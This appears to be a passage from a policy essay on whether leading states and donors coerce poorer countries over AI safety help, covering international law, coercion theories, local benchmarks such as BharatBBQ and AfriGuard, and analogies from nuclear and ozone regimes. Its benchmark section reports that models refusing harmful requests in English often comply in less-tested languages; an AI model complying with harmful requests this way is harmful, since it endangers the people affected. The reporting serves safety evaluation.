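International law prohibits states from coercing one another in certain matters. The UN General Assembly declared in its 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration that no state may use economic, political or other measures to coerce another into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. The declaration does not bind states by itself, but it influenced the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. The court held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy.

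In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had intervened unlawfully by arming and training the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had also ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo. The Court could not regard these economic measures as a breach of the rule against intervention, although it found that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship between the two countries. It said that a state may stop trading when it likes unless a treaty or other specific commitment requires it to continue. The general rule therefore gives little protection to a government that is afraid of losing foreign AI help, so such a government should get a written agreement.

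The Court called coercion the essence of unlawful intervention but did not define it. According to *On Coercion in International Law* (2019), neither later judgments nor scholars have supplied the missing definition. Milanovic offers two models in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*. In coercion as extortion, a state makes a demand and threatens or inflicts harm to make another state comply. In coercion as control, a state deprives another of the ability to control its own choices, even without demanding anything. A leading state that shut down the AI running another country's payment system might fit the control model, whatever reasons it gave.

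Milanovic also explains that some lawyers prefer to leave economic measures out of the definition of coercion because the rule against intervention has no exceptions. Any coercive measure on a protected matter is unlawful, however good its purpose. Milanovic would rather accept that economic pressure can be coercive and then ask whether the target state was free to decide the matter. If a state has accepted a legal obligation, pressure to make it comply is generally not unlawful intervention, though it may break other rules. On this view, a donor has more freedom to press a country to keep a treaty commitment to report AI incidents than to press it to sign the treaty.

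States disagree about economic pressure partly because some are much better placed to use it. According to the Leiden Law Blog's *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument*, armed force is the only form of coercion that international law bans outright, so economic pressure falls under the vaguer rule against intervention. Batinga (2024) finds that governments in the Global North largely regard sanctions as a good way to curb human rights abuses without war, while developing countries have often condemned them at the UN. Western governments also long resisted international limits on economic pressure. *Two Approaches to Economic Coercion* (2024) describes how they began to question such pressure when China used its own economic power. In 2023, the G7 leaders expressed "serious concern" about economic coercion.

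The EU has since written a law against such coercion. The draft that the legal scholar Andersen discusses covers trade or investment restrictions that one country uses to get another to do something it has no international obligation to do. By that definition, a European threat to restrict trade with a state that declined a voluntary AI safety pledge would look much like the conduct the law is meant to deter.

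The rule against intervention binds states. A company that pressures a ministry on its own behalf may break a contract or a competition law, but it does not violate this rule.

### Six proposals compared

The philosophical accounts agree about the easiest cases but disagree about many proposals that leaders are likely to make. Every "yes" in the table assumes that the recipient would be much worse off refusing than accepting. Zimmerman uses the expected baseline to identify threats, so his column lists only the offers he would also count as coercive.

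| Proposal | Threat against the expected baseline? | Coercive on Wertheimer's test? | Coercive offer for Zimmerman? | Coercive for Feinberg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free tools with no strings | No | No | No | No |
| Tools only for those who adopt the donor's standard | No | Only if the donor owes the tools and there is no substitute | If the donor blocks other sources | If going without is unacceptable |
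| Advanced chips only for buyers who accept security rules | Yes, if buyers could get them freely before and have no other seller | Probably not | If the seller's government blocks other sellers | If the buyer cannot do without them |
| Market access only for those who accept safety principles | Yes, for those already in the market | Not if the rules are fair and break no trade agreement | If the market's owner closes off other markets | If losing the market is unacceptable |
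| Help withdrawn from a dependent recipient unless it complies | Yes | If the donor promised or owes continued help | Already a threat | If losing the help is unacceptable |
| Technology in return for restraint | No | Only if the donor owes the technology and there is no substitute | If the donor created the recipient's weakness | If going without is unacceptable |

A donor can gain influence even when its tools are free, because a ministry may come to rely on a test suite that only the donor can update. Publishing the suite's code reduces that risk.

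Suppose a leading state has let a middle power buy advanced chips freely and now requires buyers to guard them and report where they are. These terms are worse than those the buyer may have come to expect, but a shop that raises its prices does not threaten its customers if they can buy elsewhere. Whether the new terms are coercive therefore depends on the other sellers. Zimmerman thinks that a man who quietly corners the market in penicillin coerces a sick customer when he charges her an outrageous price, but that a man whose stock is the only one to survive an accident merely exploits her. A state that persuaded every other chip producer to refuse the buyer would be more like the man who cornered the market. Wertheimer would still ask whether the buyer had any right to the chips, and it probably had none.

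In June 2026, the American government similarly ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest AI models. The company took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply, though it did not think the government's security concern warranted the order, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026) adds that these partners would first have to pass a formal security check.

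The scheme would make foreign users better off than they were under the ban, but they needed it only because the American government had just removed their access. Zimmerman's example of two prosecutors helps in judging whether such an offer is coercive. The first brings a serious charge because he believes he can prove it, and later thinks of offering a plea bargain. The second has a weak case and brings the same charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second coerces. American officials resemble the first prosecutor if they blocked access because they feared attacks and then looked for a safe way to restore it. They resemble the second if they blocked it to gain something from their allies. Their stated reason was national security, and Anthropic's disagreement is not evidence of a different motive.

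In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that agreeing to the principles of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) should be a condition for access to markets, the news agency dpa-AFX reported. The Élysée published the call, whose signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the announcement set no timetable and no penalties. Two weeks after the announcement, Macron said in a video message to a UN summit in Barbados that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

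Whether the condition is coercive depends largely on whether companies or countries would have to agree to it. If it applied to companies, it would resemble the safety rules for imported toys. A company that already sells in France would lose market access it expected to keep, but no company has a right to sell products that fail fair safety rules. If the condition applied to countries, a government that refused to sign could lose export markets for companies that had done nothing wrong. That would put pressure on its foreign policy, which is one of the choices the Nicaragua judgment protects, although the judgment also suggests that restricting trade is not unlawful by itself. The principles also concern frontier models, so it would make little sense to require the developer in São Paulo to agree to them before selling her crop disease app.

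The accounts disagree most sharply over the withdrawal of help. Suppose an institute has tested every update of the chatbot for three years, and the ministry has let its own two testers leave. The institute now says it will stop testing next month unless the ministry supports its standard at an international meeting. Zimmerman discusses a similar case, in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no obligation to give and is asking for something just, but Zimmerman still considers this a coercive threat. On a purely moral baseline, however, the institute is threatening the ministry only if it owes the ministry further help.

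Zimmerman's answer is better here, because the institute is using the ministry's dependence to control a decision that has nothing to do with testing. Defenders of the moral baseline could reach the same conclusion by arguing that if the institute encourages the ministry to rely on its help, it owes reasonable notice before stopping. If the institute had run out of money, it would not be coercing anyone, though callers could suffer just as much.

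Technology in return for restraint, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of civil nuclear technology, looks like a fair exchange when the weaker state can refuse and carry on with its own research as before. If the leader adds sanctions for refusing, the offer becomes a throffer, an offer combined with a threat. Zimmerman would also call the deal coercive if the leader had earlier cut off the weaker state's chips to make it accept. And if restraint gradually makes the weaker state lose the ability to resume its research, the leader can later change the terms at will, so a voluntary agreement could end in domination without any threat.

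### Fear of retaliation and the demand for an off switch

A poorer state may also face pressure not to regulate foreign AI. Dias points out that the EU's AI Act, which also applies to foreign companies, drew threats of tariffs and other trade measures. A developing country that required similar documents and tests might face the same response, and most developing countries have too little political or economic power to withstand it, especially if they depend on foreign aid. Dias infers this risk from the EU's experience and does not document a case in a developing country.

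Suppose a leading state did tell the ministry's government to drop a law requiring safety tests or face new tariffs. If the law would prevent $5 million of harm a year and the tariffs would cost $80 million in exports, few governments would keep the law. The tariffs would leave the country worse off than it expected to be, and Feinberg would regard the pressure as overwhelming. The threat would also be coercive under Wertheimer's test if the tariffs broke a trade agreement. And the demand would concern how the country protects its own citizens, which is clearly for it to decide.

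Perhaps more often, nobody makes a threat. Officials read about the tariffs threatened against Europe, remember who pays for their vaccines, and leave the tests out of the bill. Pettit's idea of domination covers this, but Nozick's conditions do not, because no one has told the government anything. Such cases are hard to document because there is no letter or speech to quote, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Several countries could reduce the risk by adopting the same requirement together, because punishing ten trading partners costs more than punishing one.

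Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wants buyers to set conditions of their own. At the November summit, which Barbados hosted with the UN, she said a government must be able to cut off an AI system it has bought. The Berliner Zeitung reported that she wanted this to be a condition of purchase. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reported that she also supported holding an AI laboratory accountable if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados.

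None of the accounts would normally count Mottley's demand as coercive. A vendor that refuses loses a sale it had no right to, and the condition concerns a risk to the buyer's own citizens. The more likely problem is that a large vendor will decline, because Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people. Refusing would be harder to defend if the vendor had signed the Paris Call, because developers who signed it promised to provide ways of interrupting their models, according to Libnanews.

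Giving the buyer an off switch does not prevent the supplier from shutting the system off too. According to Japan Today, Macron warned in June that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. The ministry therefore needs both the right to stop the chatbot when it gives dangerous advice and a guarantee that the vendor will not stop it without notice. A longer notice period would give the ministry time to move callers to another service or to nurses.

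### A working test

A donor drafting its terms, or a recipient reading them, could ask six questions:

1. If the recipient refuses, will the donor leave it worse off than if the donor had made no proposal?
2. Would the donor be withholding something it already owes, such as a warning about a fault in its own product?
3. Has the donor removed or blocked the recipient's other options?
4. Could the recipient refuse without unacceptable harm to its people?
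5. Does the condition reduce a risk connected with the help?
6. Can the donor change or end the help whenever it likes?

A proposal is coercive if the recipient cannot reasonably refuse it and the donor would make the recipient worse off for refusing, is withholding something it owes the recipient, or has blocked the recipient's alternatives. This rule combines Zimmerman's account with Wertheimer's, so it counts a few more proposals as coercive than either philosopher would. Erring in this direction is sensible for a donor because it can usually change its terms easily.

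If the recipient cannot refuse the help, but the donor did not cause this, the donor is not coercing the recipient but could easily exploit it. The donor should then ask for no more than a fair share of its own costs and whatever safety requires. A condition unrelated to the help, such as a vote at an international meeting, is a sign that the donor is buying influence. If the donor can end the help at will, the recipient should ask for a notice period and its own copies of the tools and results.

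Suppose an institute offers the ministry private test questions if the ministry promises not to publish them. That condition is acceptable because the institute has a good reason to keep the questions private and has not blocked any other source. The ministry could also refuse and write its own questions, though more slowly. But if the institute could demand its questions back at any time, the ministry might be unable to test the next update, so it should ask to keep them for as long as it uses the chatbot.

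## Standards that are imposed without threats or do not fit local conditions

Suppose a development bank will pay for a health ministry's chatbot only if the vendor passes a test suite from an institute in London. The bank is making an offer, not a threat, but the ministry will probably accept the suite as it is, because other funders expect it too and local auditors know no other. Nobody from the ministry's country helped choose the questions, which are all in English.

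A standard can be imposed without threats when the recipient had no part in writing it, buyers or funders expect it, and no workable alternative exists. All three conditions matter. A ministry that dislikes a foreign test can ignore it if no buyer or funder expects it, or use another if a workable one exists. If the ministry's own people helped write the test, it will probably have fewer objections.

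*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes two ways AI standards are imposed on countries without threats. EU rules spread far beyond Europe, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect, and poorer countries come under pressure to follow laws that overlook their circumstances. Large companies also set standards in practice, because most countries have to use these companies' models regardless of local needs.

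At the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that states with little capacity may have to align with dominant frameworks that do not reflect local realities, or risk exclusion from data flows, trade and investment (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*, automatic transcript). If whoever writes such a framework can also change it at will, this pressure comes close to domination.

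### Who writes the rules

The UN AI Advisory Body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The count excludes UN agreements such as that year's two General Assembly resolutions on AI, in which every member state had a say.

Two years later, Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired the Geneva session on safety, used the same number, saying that 118 countries were not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance. This is probably the old count, so it may miss recent changes. Japan told the session that about 70 countries and regions now endorse the principles of its Hiroshima AI Process, which began among the G7. But endorsing principles is easier than helping to write them. Even attending can be hard.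 A speaker from an Indian research centre said he was reading a colleague's statement because she could not get a visa in time.

Pakistan's delegate said that a small number of states and firms too often set the benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and that if developing countries were absent, standards would be "exported rather than shared". Costa Rica's minister argued that whoever has the most computing power also has more influence over which risks people measure, which benchmarks they accept and which languages they test. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

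*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that South Africa wanted frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. In the United Nations transcript, which seems to skip part of the statement, South Africa's delegate also said that the pursuit of digital sovereignty, though legitimate, could create regulatory silos and uneven standards.

### What counts as a safety problem

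Liz Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa distinguishes between model risks and deployment risks. Model risks come from a system's capabilities, such as deceiving people or helping with a biological attack. Deployment risks come from how a system interacts with the institutions that use it and the people it affects. Her examples include credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause such harm.

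Orembo also argues that safety proposals often assume that institutions work. A transparency report is useful where journalists read it, courts hear complaints and a regulator can impose a fine. Callers would be no safer if the vendor reported that its chatbot gave dangerous answers in one of the ministry's four languages but no one in the country had the power to act on the report.

Poorer countries also differ from one another. Dias reports that fraud by criminal groups is among the most prevalent AI risks in Southeast Asia, while Pacific Island nations are particularly concerned about AI's environmental effects and respect for indigenous data. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's 2024 AI strategy as having one category for environmental risks, such as electronic waste and pressure on water supplies, and another for risks to African values. The EU's AI Act instead sorts systems by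 how risky their use is.

The main reply is that severe risks from AI models affect every country, whatever its government's priorities. The lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, an annual review by hundreds of experts, told the Geneva session that AI may make biological attacks easier to carry out. A speaker from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, said that a malfunction in one country can disrupt infrastructure or supply chains in another. An engineered epidemic would spread to the ministry's country even if its government had never discussed biological weapons, and its hospitals would probably cope worse than most.

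This is a good reason for someone to test frontier models for such dangers, but a weaker reason for the ministry to do it. The ministry can do almost nothing about what a frontier model knows about viruses, but it can do a great deal about what its own chatbot tells parents. Orembo herself calls the frontier concerns legitimate. The practical dispute is over whether the leaders who offer help or the ministry should decide what that help covers, and the ministry has the better claim.

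The two kinds of risk also overlap. Digital Trends reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Orembo counts language failures as deployment risks, but this fault existed before deployment, and a tester with the right questions could have found it in a laboratory. Conversely, a model that refuses to help with a weapon when asked in English may help when asked in a language its developers hardly tested. People who care only about the most severe risks therefore also have reason to test in less widely spoken languages.

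### Rebuilding a bias test for India

A bias test written for one country can miss bias in another. BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) covers categories that matter in the United States, such as race, age and religion, but leaves out caste. An Indian company could have used BBQ to check a recruitment tool and found nothing wrong, even if the tool steered Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, towards low-status jobs.

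*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adapts the BBQ test to India. Each BBQ question comes from a template, a short story with gaps for the people's names or groups. In one of the Indian templates, two people discuss their financial plans, and one has a surname common among the Baniya, a caste stereotyped as business-minded. The question is which of the two is business-minded. The short version of the story doesn't reveal this, so the model should answer "unknown". A longer version gives the answer, and if that answer contradicts the stereotype, a model that still picks the stereotype is ignoring the evidence.

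The researchers first put an open-ended form online to find out which stereotypes Indians hold. They received 241 replies from all regions and kept only stereotypes that at least three people mentioned. They added others from published studies, then searched for news or research articles to confirm each one. This left 307 stereotypes, which they used to sort BBQ's templates.

| What they did | Templates | Example |
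|---|---|---|
| Removed | 16, besides those on race | A question about whether a Jewish man was a greedy scammer |
| Changed | 20 | An American shop became Big Bazaar, an Indian chain |
| Kept | 164 | Most questions on age, disability and gender |
| Wrote | 139 | All 25 on caste and all 41 on region |

Two people who knew Indian society well reviewed each new template, and the team used it only if both approved. The resulting 323 templates produced 49,108 English examples. Software translated these into Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Telugu, Tamil, Odia and Assamese, then back into English, and measured how close the result was to the original. If the similarity score was 0.75 or lower, a speaker of the language checked the translation and corrected any errors. Two more speakers of each language rated a sample of the translations that had passed.

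The team also needed a new bias score, because an existing one can miss bias in a model that always follows the stereotype. The existing score takes the number of times a model picks the stereotyped group when the answer is unknown, subtracts the number of times it picks the other group, and divides by the number of questions. Half the questions ask who fits the stereotype and half ask who does not. Over 100 questions, such a model therefore picks each group 50 times and scores (50 − 50)/100 = 0, which looks fair. The new score adds up the answers that agree with the stereotype, which gives (50 + 50)/100 = 1.

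Tomar and colleagues tested five families of fairly small open models and found that bias was usually worse in the Indian languages. By the older measure, Google's Gemma scored 0.025 in English and 0.15 in Bengali when the answer was unknown. Local questions measure different things from the original BBQ, and they do not always make a model look worse. When the story contained the answer, Llama's disability score was 0.11 on the original and 0.33 on the local questions, but when it did not, its age score fell from 0.55 to about zero.

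The adapted test also has gaps. People who answer an online form are unlikely to represent 1.4 billion Indians, and the three-mention rule may have excluded stereotypes about small communities. About half of the final templates came from BBQ unchanged, so the Indian team saved a lot of work by starting from a foreign test. Translating BBQ without adapting it would have taken even less work, but it would not have tested for caste bias.

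### Safety failures in less-used languages

According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, training a model in English to refuse harmful requests does not reliably make it refuse them in other languages. The size of this gap varies widely. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages including Hausa, Igbo and Igala, suggests that a model that is about 90 percent safe in English may fail 35 to 55 percent of the time in these languages.

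*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison across ten African languages. An AI model wrote harmful and harmless requests based on situations in each country, and native speakers checked them. The researchers gave ten models the requests in both the African languages and English. Another AI model graded the replies from 0 to 100 for how safely they handled the request and, separately, for the quality of the language.

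| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap is only two points for the best commercial model but 44 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. OpenAI made both the grader and the top model, so the top model's scores may be too high, but that kind of bias could not explain most of Llama's gap. Small open models are the cheapest to run, so a developer with little money is more likely to use one. The ministry should ask its vendor which model the chatbot uses, because a good result for a company's best model is little evidence of how its cheapest will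 perform.

Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with harmful requests because their answers were garbled or incomplete, rather than because they recognised the danger. A tester who counts only whether the model helped will record these failures as successes. The protection they provide could disappear if the model's grammar improves, and in the meantime a parent who asks about a fever may get a garbled answer too.

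Developers often add a separate filter to screen requests, but *UbuntuGuard* (2026) warns that many of these filters work less well in African languages than their high English scores suggest. Azime and colleagues trained a filter on African data and found it competitive with models up to 30 times its size, so a poorer developer may be able to close part of the gap cheaply once someone has paid for the data.

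### Copying the form without the function

Even a ministry that adopts a good template may be no safer. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, use the term isomorphic mimicry for governments and agencies that adopt the outward form of successful institutions elsewhere and so hide the fact that their own do not work. In *Looking like a state*, a book chapter on the same subject, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock write that "looks like" replaces "does". The idea comes from biology, where some harmless butterflies avoid being eaten by looking like a species that tastes bad. Public Finance Focus' *Development* (2012) traces how it passed into the sociology of organisations and then into development policy.

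Donors can encourage this by rewarding visible forms, such as a new law or office, which are easier to measure than better decisions. Pritchett and colleagues add that donors often then expect the new organisation to do too much too soon, a problem the researchers call premature load bearing. The result may be a capability trap, in which years of reform do not make the state more capable.

Uganda is a documented example. *Overcoming the limits of institutional reform in Uganda* (Andrews and Bategeka, 2013) describes three decades of reform that produced laws and structures among the best in Africa, in areas from procurement to fighting corruption, but officials often did not implement the laws and carried out the new procedures poorly. Yanguas (2017), in *Varieties of state-building in Africa*, attributes this to politics. The government introduced highly visible reforms to secure donor money,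 as long as they did not threaten its hold on power. He also warns against applying the idea of mimicry to every country, since Rwanda's rulers protected some reforms because they thought a capable, impartial state would strengthen their legitimacy at home.

None of these studies is about AI, but the same fault would be fairly easy to recognise in an AI safety template:

| Template | Sign that only the form is there | Sign that it works |
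|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | It names a risk committee that has never met | Officials have delayed or changed a launch because of it |
| Incident form | The chatbot takes 10,000 calls a day and nobody has filed a report in a year | Reports arrive, and someone can say what changed as a result |
| Test suite | The vendor passes every time, in English | Some tests fail, in the languages callers speak |
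| Staff training | Certificates on the wall, and a consultant who runs every test | The staff can test an update on their own |

A year without incident reports could mean that the chatbot is very good or that dangerous answers are going unreported. The ministry can check by having a nurse listen to 200 calls. If she finds six dangerous answers and the incident log is empty, the reporting form is not working.

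Some copying is sensible. Pritchett and colleagues accept that a vaccine works everywhere and that nobody needs to reinvent it. General test software such as Inspect can be copied in the same way. A foreign template can prompt a ministry to decide who may stop a launch, but the ministry has to make that decision itself because the answer depends on its own laws, staff and politics.

### The cost of too many standards

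If every government wrote its own rules, small developers would suffer first. Suppose the developer in São Paulo wants to sell her crop disease app in ten countries. If each required its own safety report at $8,000, she would spend $80,000. If all ten accepted one common report costing $12,000 and each added a local test at $2,000, she would spend $32,000. Faced with the higher cost, she might sell only in the three largest markets, leaving farmers elsewhere with a worse app or none.

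*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that twenty governments already structure their AI governance in six distinct ways. South Korea has one broad law with detailed rules beneath it, Britain and Australia cover AI through many lesser instruments, and Chile and Nigeria each had a single proposal and nothing in force.

Different rules can also use the same word for different requirements. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told the Geneva session that transparency in an ISO standard means being able to explain a model's behaviour, whereas under the EU's AI Act it means keeping evidence such as system logs. His company tried to use AI to match requirements across different rules and found it much harder than expected.

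Variation between countries can weaken protection as well as raise costs. Gill warned that developers may move to countries with weaker oversight. If governments define incidents differently, a warning from one may never reach another. An adviser to the government of the United Arab Emirates told the session that there is currently no guaranteed route for such warnings. A government may also appeal to local conditions to avoid having its results compared. Costa Rica's minister, who opposed uniform rules, said that respect for national context must not become an excuse for systems that cannot compare evidence.

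An EU data protection official suggested aviation as an example for AI standards to follow, since the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. The comparison fits risks that are the same everywhere, such as an AI model's ability to help with a biological weapon, but it fits medical advice less well because a chatbot that is safe in English may be dangerous in Tigrinya.

### Common methods, local thresholds

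A researcher from CSIRO, Australia's science agency, who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, outlined a middle course in Geneva. Countries would agree on risk management principles and methods for evaluating AI systems, and would share their results. Each government would set the level of risk above which nobody may deploy a system. In the United Nations transcript, she gives the example of a joint exercise in which members of the international network of AI safety institutes each applied the same method to different languages and then compared the results.

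For the ministry, the common method might be to ask the chatbot 500 questions on fever, pregnancy and doses in each language and have two local clinicians grade every answer. If 1.2 percent of the answers were dangerous, a country where every caller could speak to a nurse instead might reject the chatbot under a limit of 0.5 percent, while the ministry might accept it under a limit of 2 percent because many of its callers have no other source of advice. The vendor could use the same method and form of report in both countries. If both governments published their thresholds, citizens could see what their government had accepted, and a vendor would find it harder to persuade a poor government to set a lax one.

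Local thresholds are unsuitable when the harm crosses borders. If one country allowed a model that helps people make pathogens, its neighbours would bear the risk without having agreed to it. For these risks, governments need a common minimum standard, and the states that would have to meet it should help set it.

A recipient needs some control over the questions in a test as well as the threshold for passing it. India could have set a very strict limit on scores from the bias benchmark BBQ and still learned nothing about caste bias, because BBQ doesn't test for it.

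*Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, runs on Britain's Inspect software but adds tests of caste bias, Indian languages and fraud involving Aadhaar, the national identity system. Some questions check whether a model refuses harmless requests, such as a villager asking how to enrol in Aadhaar. The results so far come from a pilot with only five samples per test. All five models refused every harmful request in the multilingual test, but a model that refuses only 80 percent of such requests would still refuse five in a row about a third of the time.

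Many smaller countries, unlike India, cannot afford to build such a suite. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union that would pool scarce experts, since few of Africa's 54 countries could run a sophisticated testing centre alone. If one of the ministry's four languages is also spoken in a neighbouring country, the two countries could write one set of questions about fever and share the clinicians' fees.

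## How help, conditions and penalties have worked in other safety fields

A garment factory can adopt a fire policy on paper by printing it and hanging it by the door. Doing only that is an example of isomorphic mimicry. The factory's practice changes when supervisors keep the exits unlocked through every shift. Whether fewer workers then die in fires also depends on the wiring and the stairs.

Other fields have tried to raise safety and performance by methods ranging from free advice, which the recipient may ignore, to penalties that can lead foreign banks to stop dealing with a country. Researchers have seldom managed to measure, in the same programme, what recipients adopted on paper, what they did in practice and how much harm occurred.

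### Free advice to textile factories

In 2008 a group of economists offered large textile firms near Mumbai free help from an international consultancy. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, they approached 66 firms, of which 34 showed interest and 17 agreed to commit their senior managers' time. The economists randomly chose 11 of the 17 for the full programme and kept the other six as a control group.

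In the trial described in J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, consultants first spent about 15 days in each treatment and control plant and gave the managers a written analysis with recommendations. They then returned to the 11 treatment firms for about 15 days a month over four months to help managers introduce 38 practices, such as recording defects by type and keeping the floor tidy to reduce accidents.

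By August 2010 the plants with the full programme had raised their use of the 38 practices by 38 percentage points. The plants that had only the written report had raised it by 12, so working alongside the managers had about three times as much effect as a good document.

The treated plants also cut defects by roughly half and raised output by 9.4 percent, and the researchers estimated that profit rose by $325,000 per plant per year. *Does Management Matter?*, the original 2013 paper, reports a 17 percent rise in productivity in the first year. The firms had apparently missed these gains because they had never heard of some practices and did not believe that others would be profitable.

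Consultants' rule of thumb is that management improvements last about three years. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) checks this with a follow-up carried out in 2017.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with the full programme | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants with the written report only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The plants with the full programme had lost 40 percent of their gain, and those with only the report had lost 66 percent. The research team had expected a steeper decline. The treated firms had also copied many of the practices to their other plants without consultants, but hardly any had spread between firms.

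The most common reason treated plants dropped a practice was the arrival of a new plant manager. Managers were also likely to take down posted written procedures and give up some tasks that needed daily attention. No plant that had adopted preventive maintenance or systematic defect recording abandoned it. A donor who trains two testers at a health ministry will therefore probably lose much of the benefit when they leave, while a method that has visibly saved the staff trouble is more likely to last.

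The study covered only seventeen firms, all of them volunteers. It measured defects and output but reported no accident figures. Most importantly, the advice made the firms richer, whereas a ministry that tests its chatbot spends money to protect callers. The ministry may therefore give up testing sooner than a mill owner would give up the practices the advice recommended.

Help of this depth takes about 75 days of expert time per plant. Giving the same amount to each of roughly 25 low-income countries would take 1,875 days, or about eight people working for a year. That would be a heavy load for one AI safety institute with 25 staff, but several institutes could manage it together.

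### Reviews among nuclear operators

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) relies on its members to help one another. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear operators founded it in Moscow in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, because they believed they shared responsibility for preventing another. It now includes every utility in the world that runs a nuclear power plant. An accident at one plant can turn voters and regulators against all the others, so careful operators have a selfish reason to help careless ones.

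WANO began its peer reviews in 1991. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) explains how a visit worked at the time. The plant asked for the review, and the station manager was the customer. A team with experience of the same work at other plants watched the staff and noted anything that fell short of the plant's own standards or the industry's. They discussed each observation until they agreed on its importance, grouped the observations under a few headings and wrote a report with recommendations.

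The reviewers compared what they saw with what they knew from their own plants, without an explicit model of good performance. Visits were therefore largely a way to pass on tacit knowledge, and the reviewers also took good ideas home.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does not publish the results of its visits to nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs similar visits, but governments arrange them and the reports have often become public. Wahlström and colleagues say that this tends to make the reports diplomatic. A station manager can admit that the night shift skips a check if the report will stay private.

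WANO became somewhat stricter after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Its *Peer review* sets out a visit every four years and a follow-up two years after each. WANO's head, Prozesky, told the EPRI Journal (2017) that the chief executive of the member company now receives a confidential score after each review. According to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), the score compares the plant's safety with the rest of the industry's. Prozesky wanted chief executives to discuss their scores with one another, which would put some pressure on the worst performers without exposing them to the public.

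Outsiders know that nuclear operators host reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which shows formal adoption, but they can measure very little beyond that. Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026), in *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*, point out that researchers have struggled to link the reviews to results because so few of the findings are public. Japan, China and South Korea all take part, but their operators and regulators put the lessons into practice unevenly.

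Severe accidents are so rare that publishing every report would still not show whether the reviews prevent them. Suppose the world's reactors averaged one severe accident a decade, and the reviews halved that rate. The chance of a decade with no severe accident would rise from 37 to 61 percent, so one such decade would be only weak evidence that the reviews work. Fukushima is also weak evidence that they do not. WANO's programme was due to reach every operating plant by 2005, but the public does not know what its reviewers told Fukushima's operator or what the operator did about it.

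### Paying for the extra cost

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to phasing them out. Poorer countries got more time because they needed to find money and introduce substitutes, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. Rich countries had phased out virtually all their CFCs by 1996. Developing countries had to cut theirs by 85 percent by 2007 and to zero by 2010, according to CSRwire.

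Developing countries also got money. *Financing environmental policies in the South* explains that industrialised countries must reimburse them for all "agreed incremental costs" of protecting the ozone layer, and that the parties set up the Multilateral Fund for this purpose in 1990. An incremental cost is what a country spends because of the treaty, beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator factory was about to buy a $600,000 production line, and a line that uses no CFCs costs $900,000, the incremental cost is $300,000.

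Donors and recipients can easily disagree about that figure, since a factory owner gains by pretending the old production line would have lasted another ten years. According to a document from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the parties decide the criteria together. Developing countries have the same voting power in the fund as donors, so donors cannot set the terms alone.

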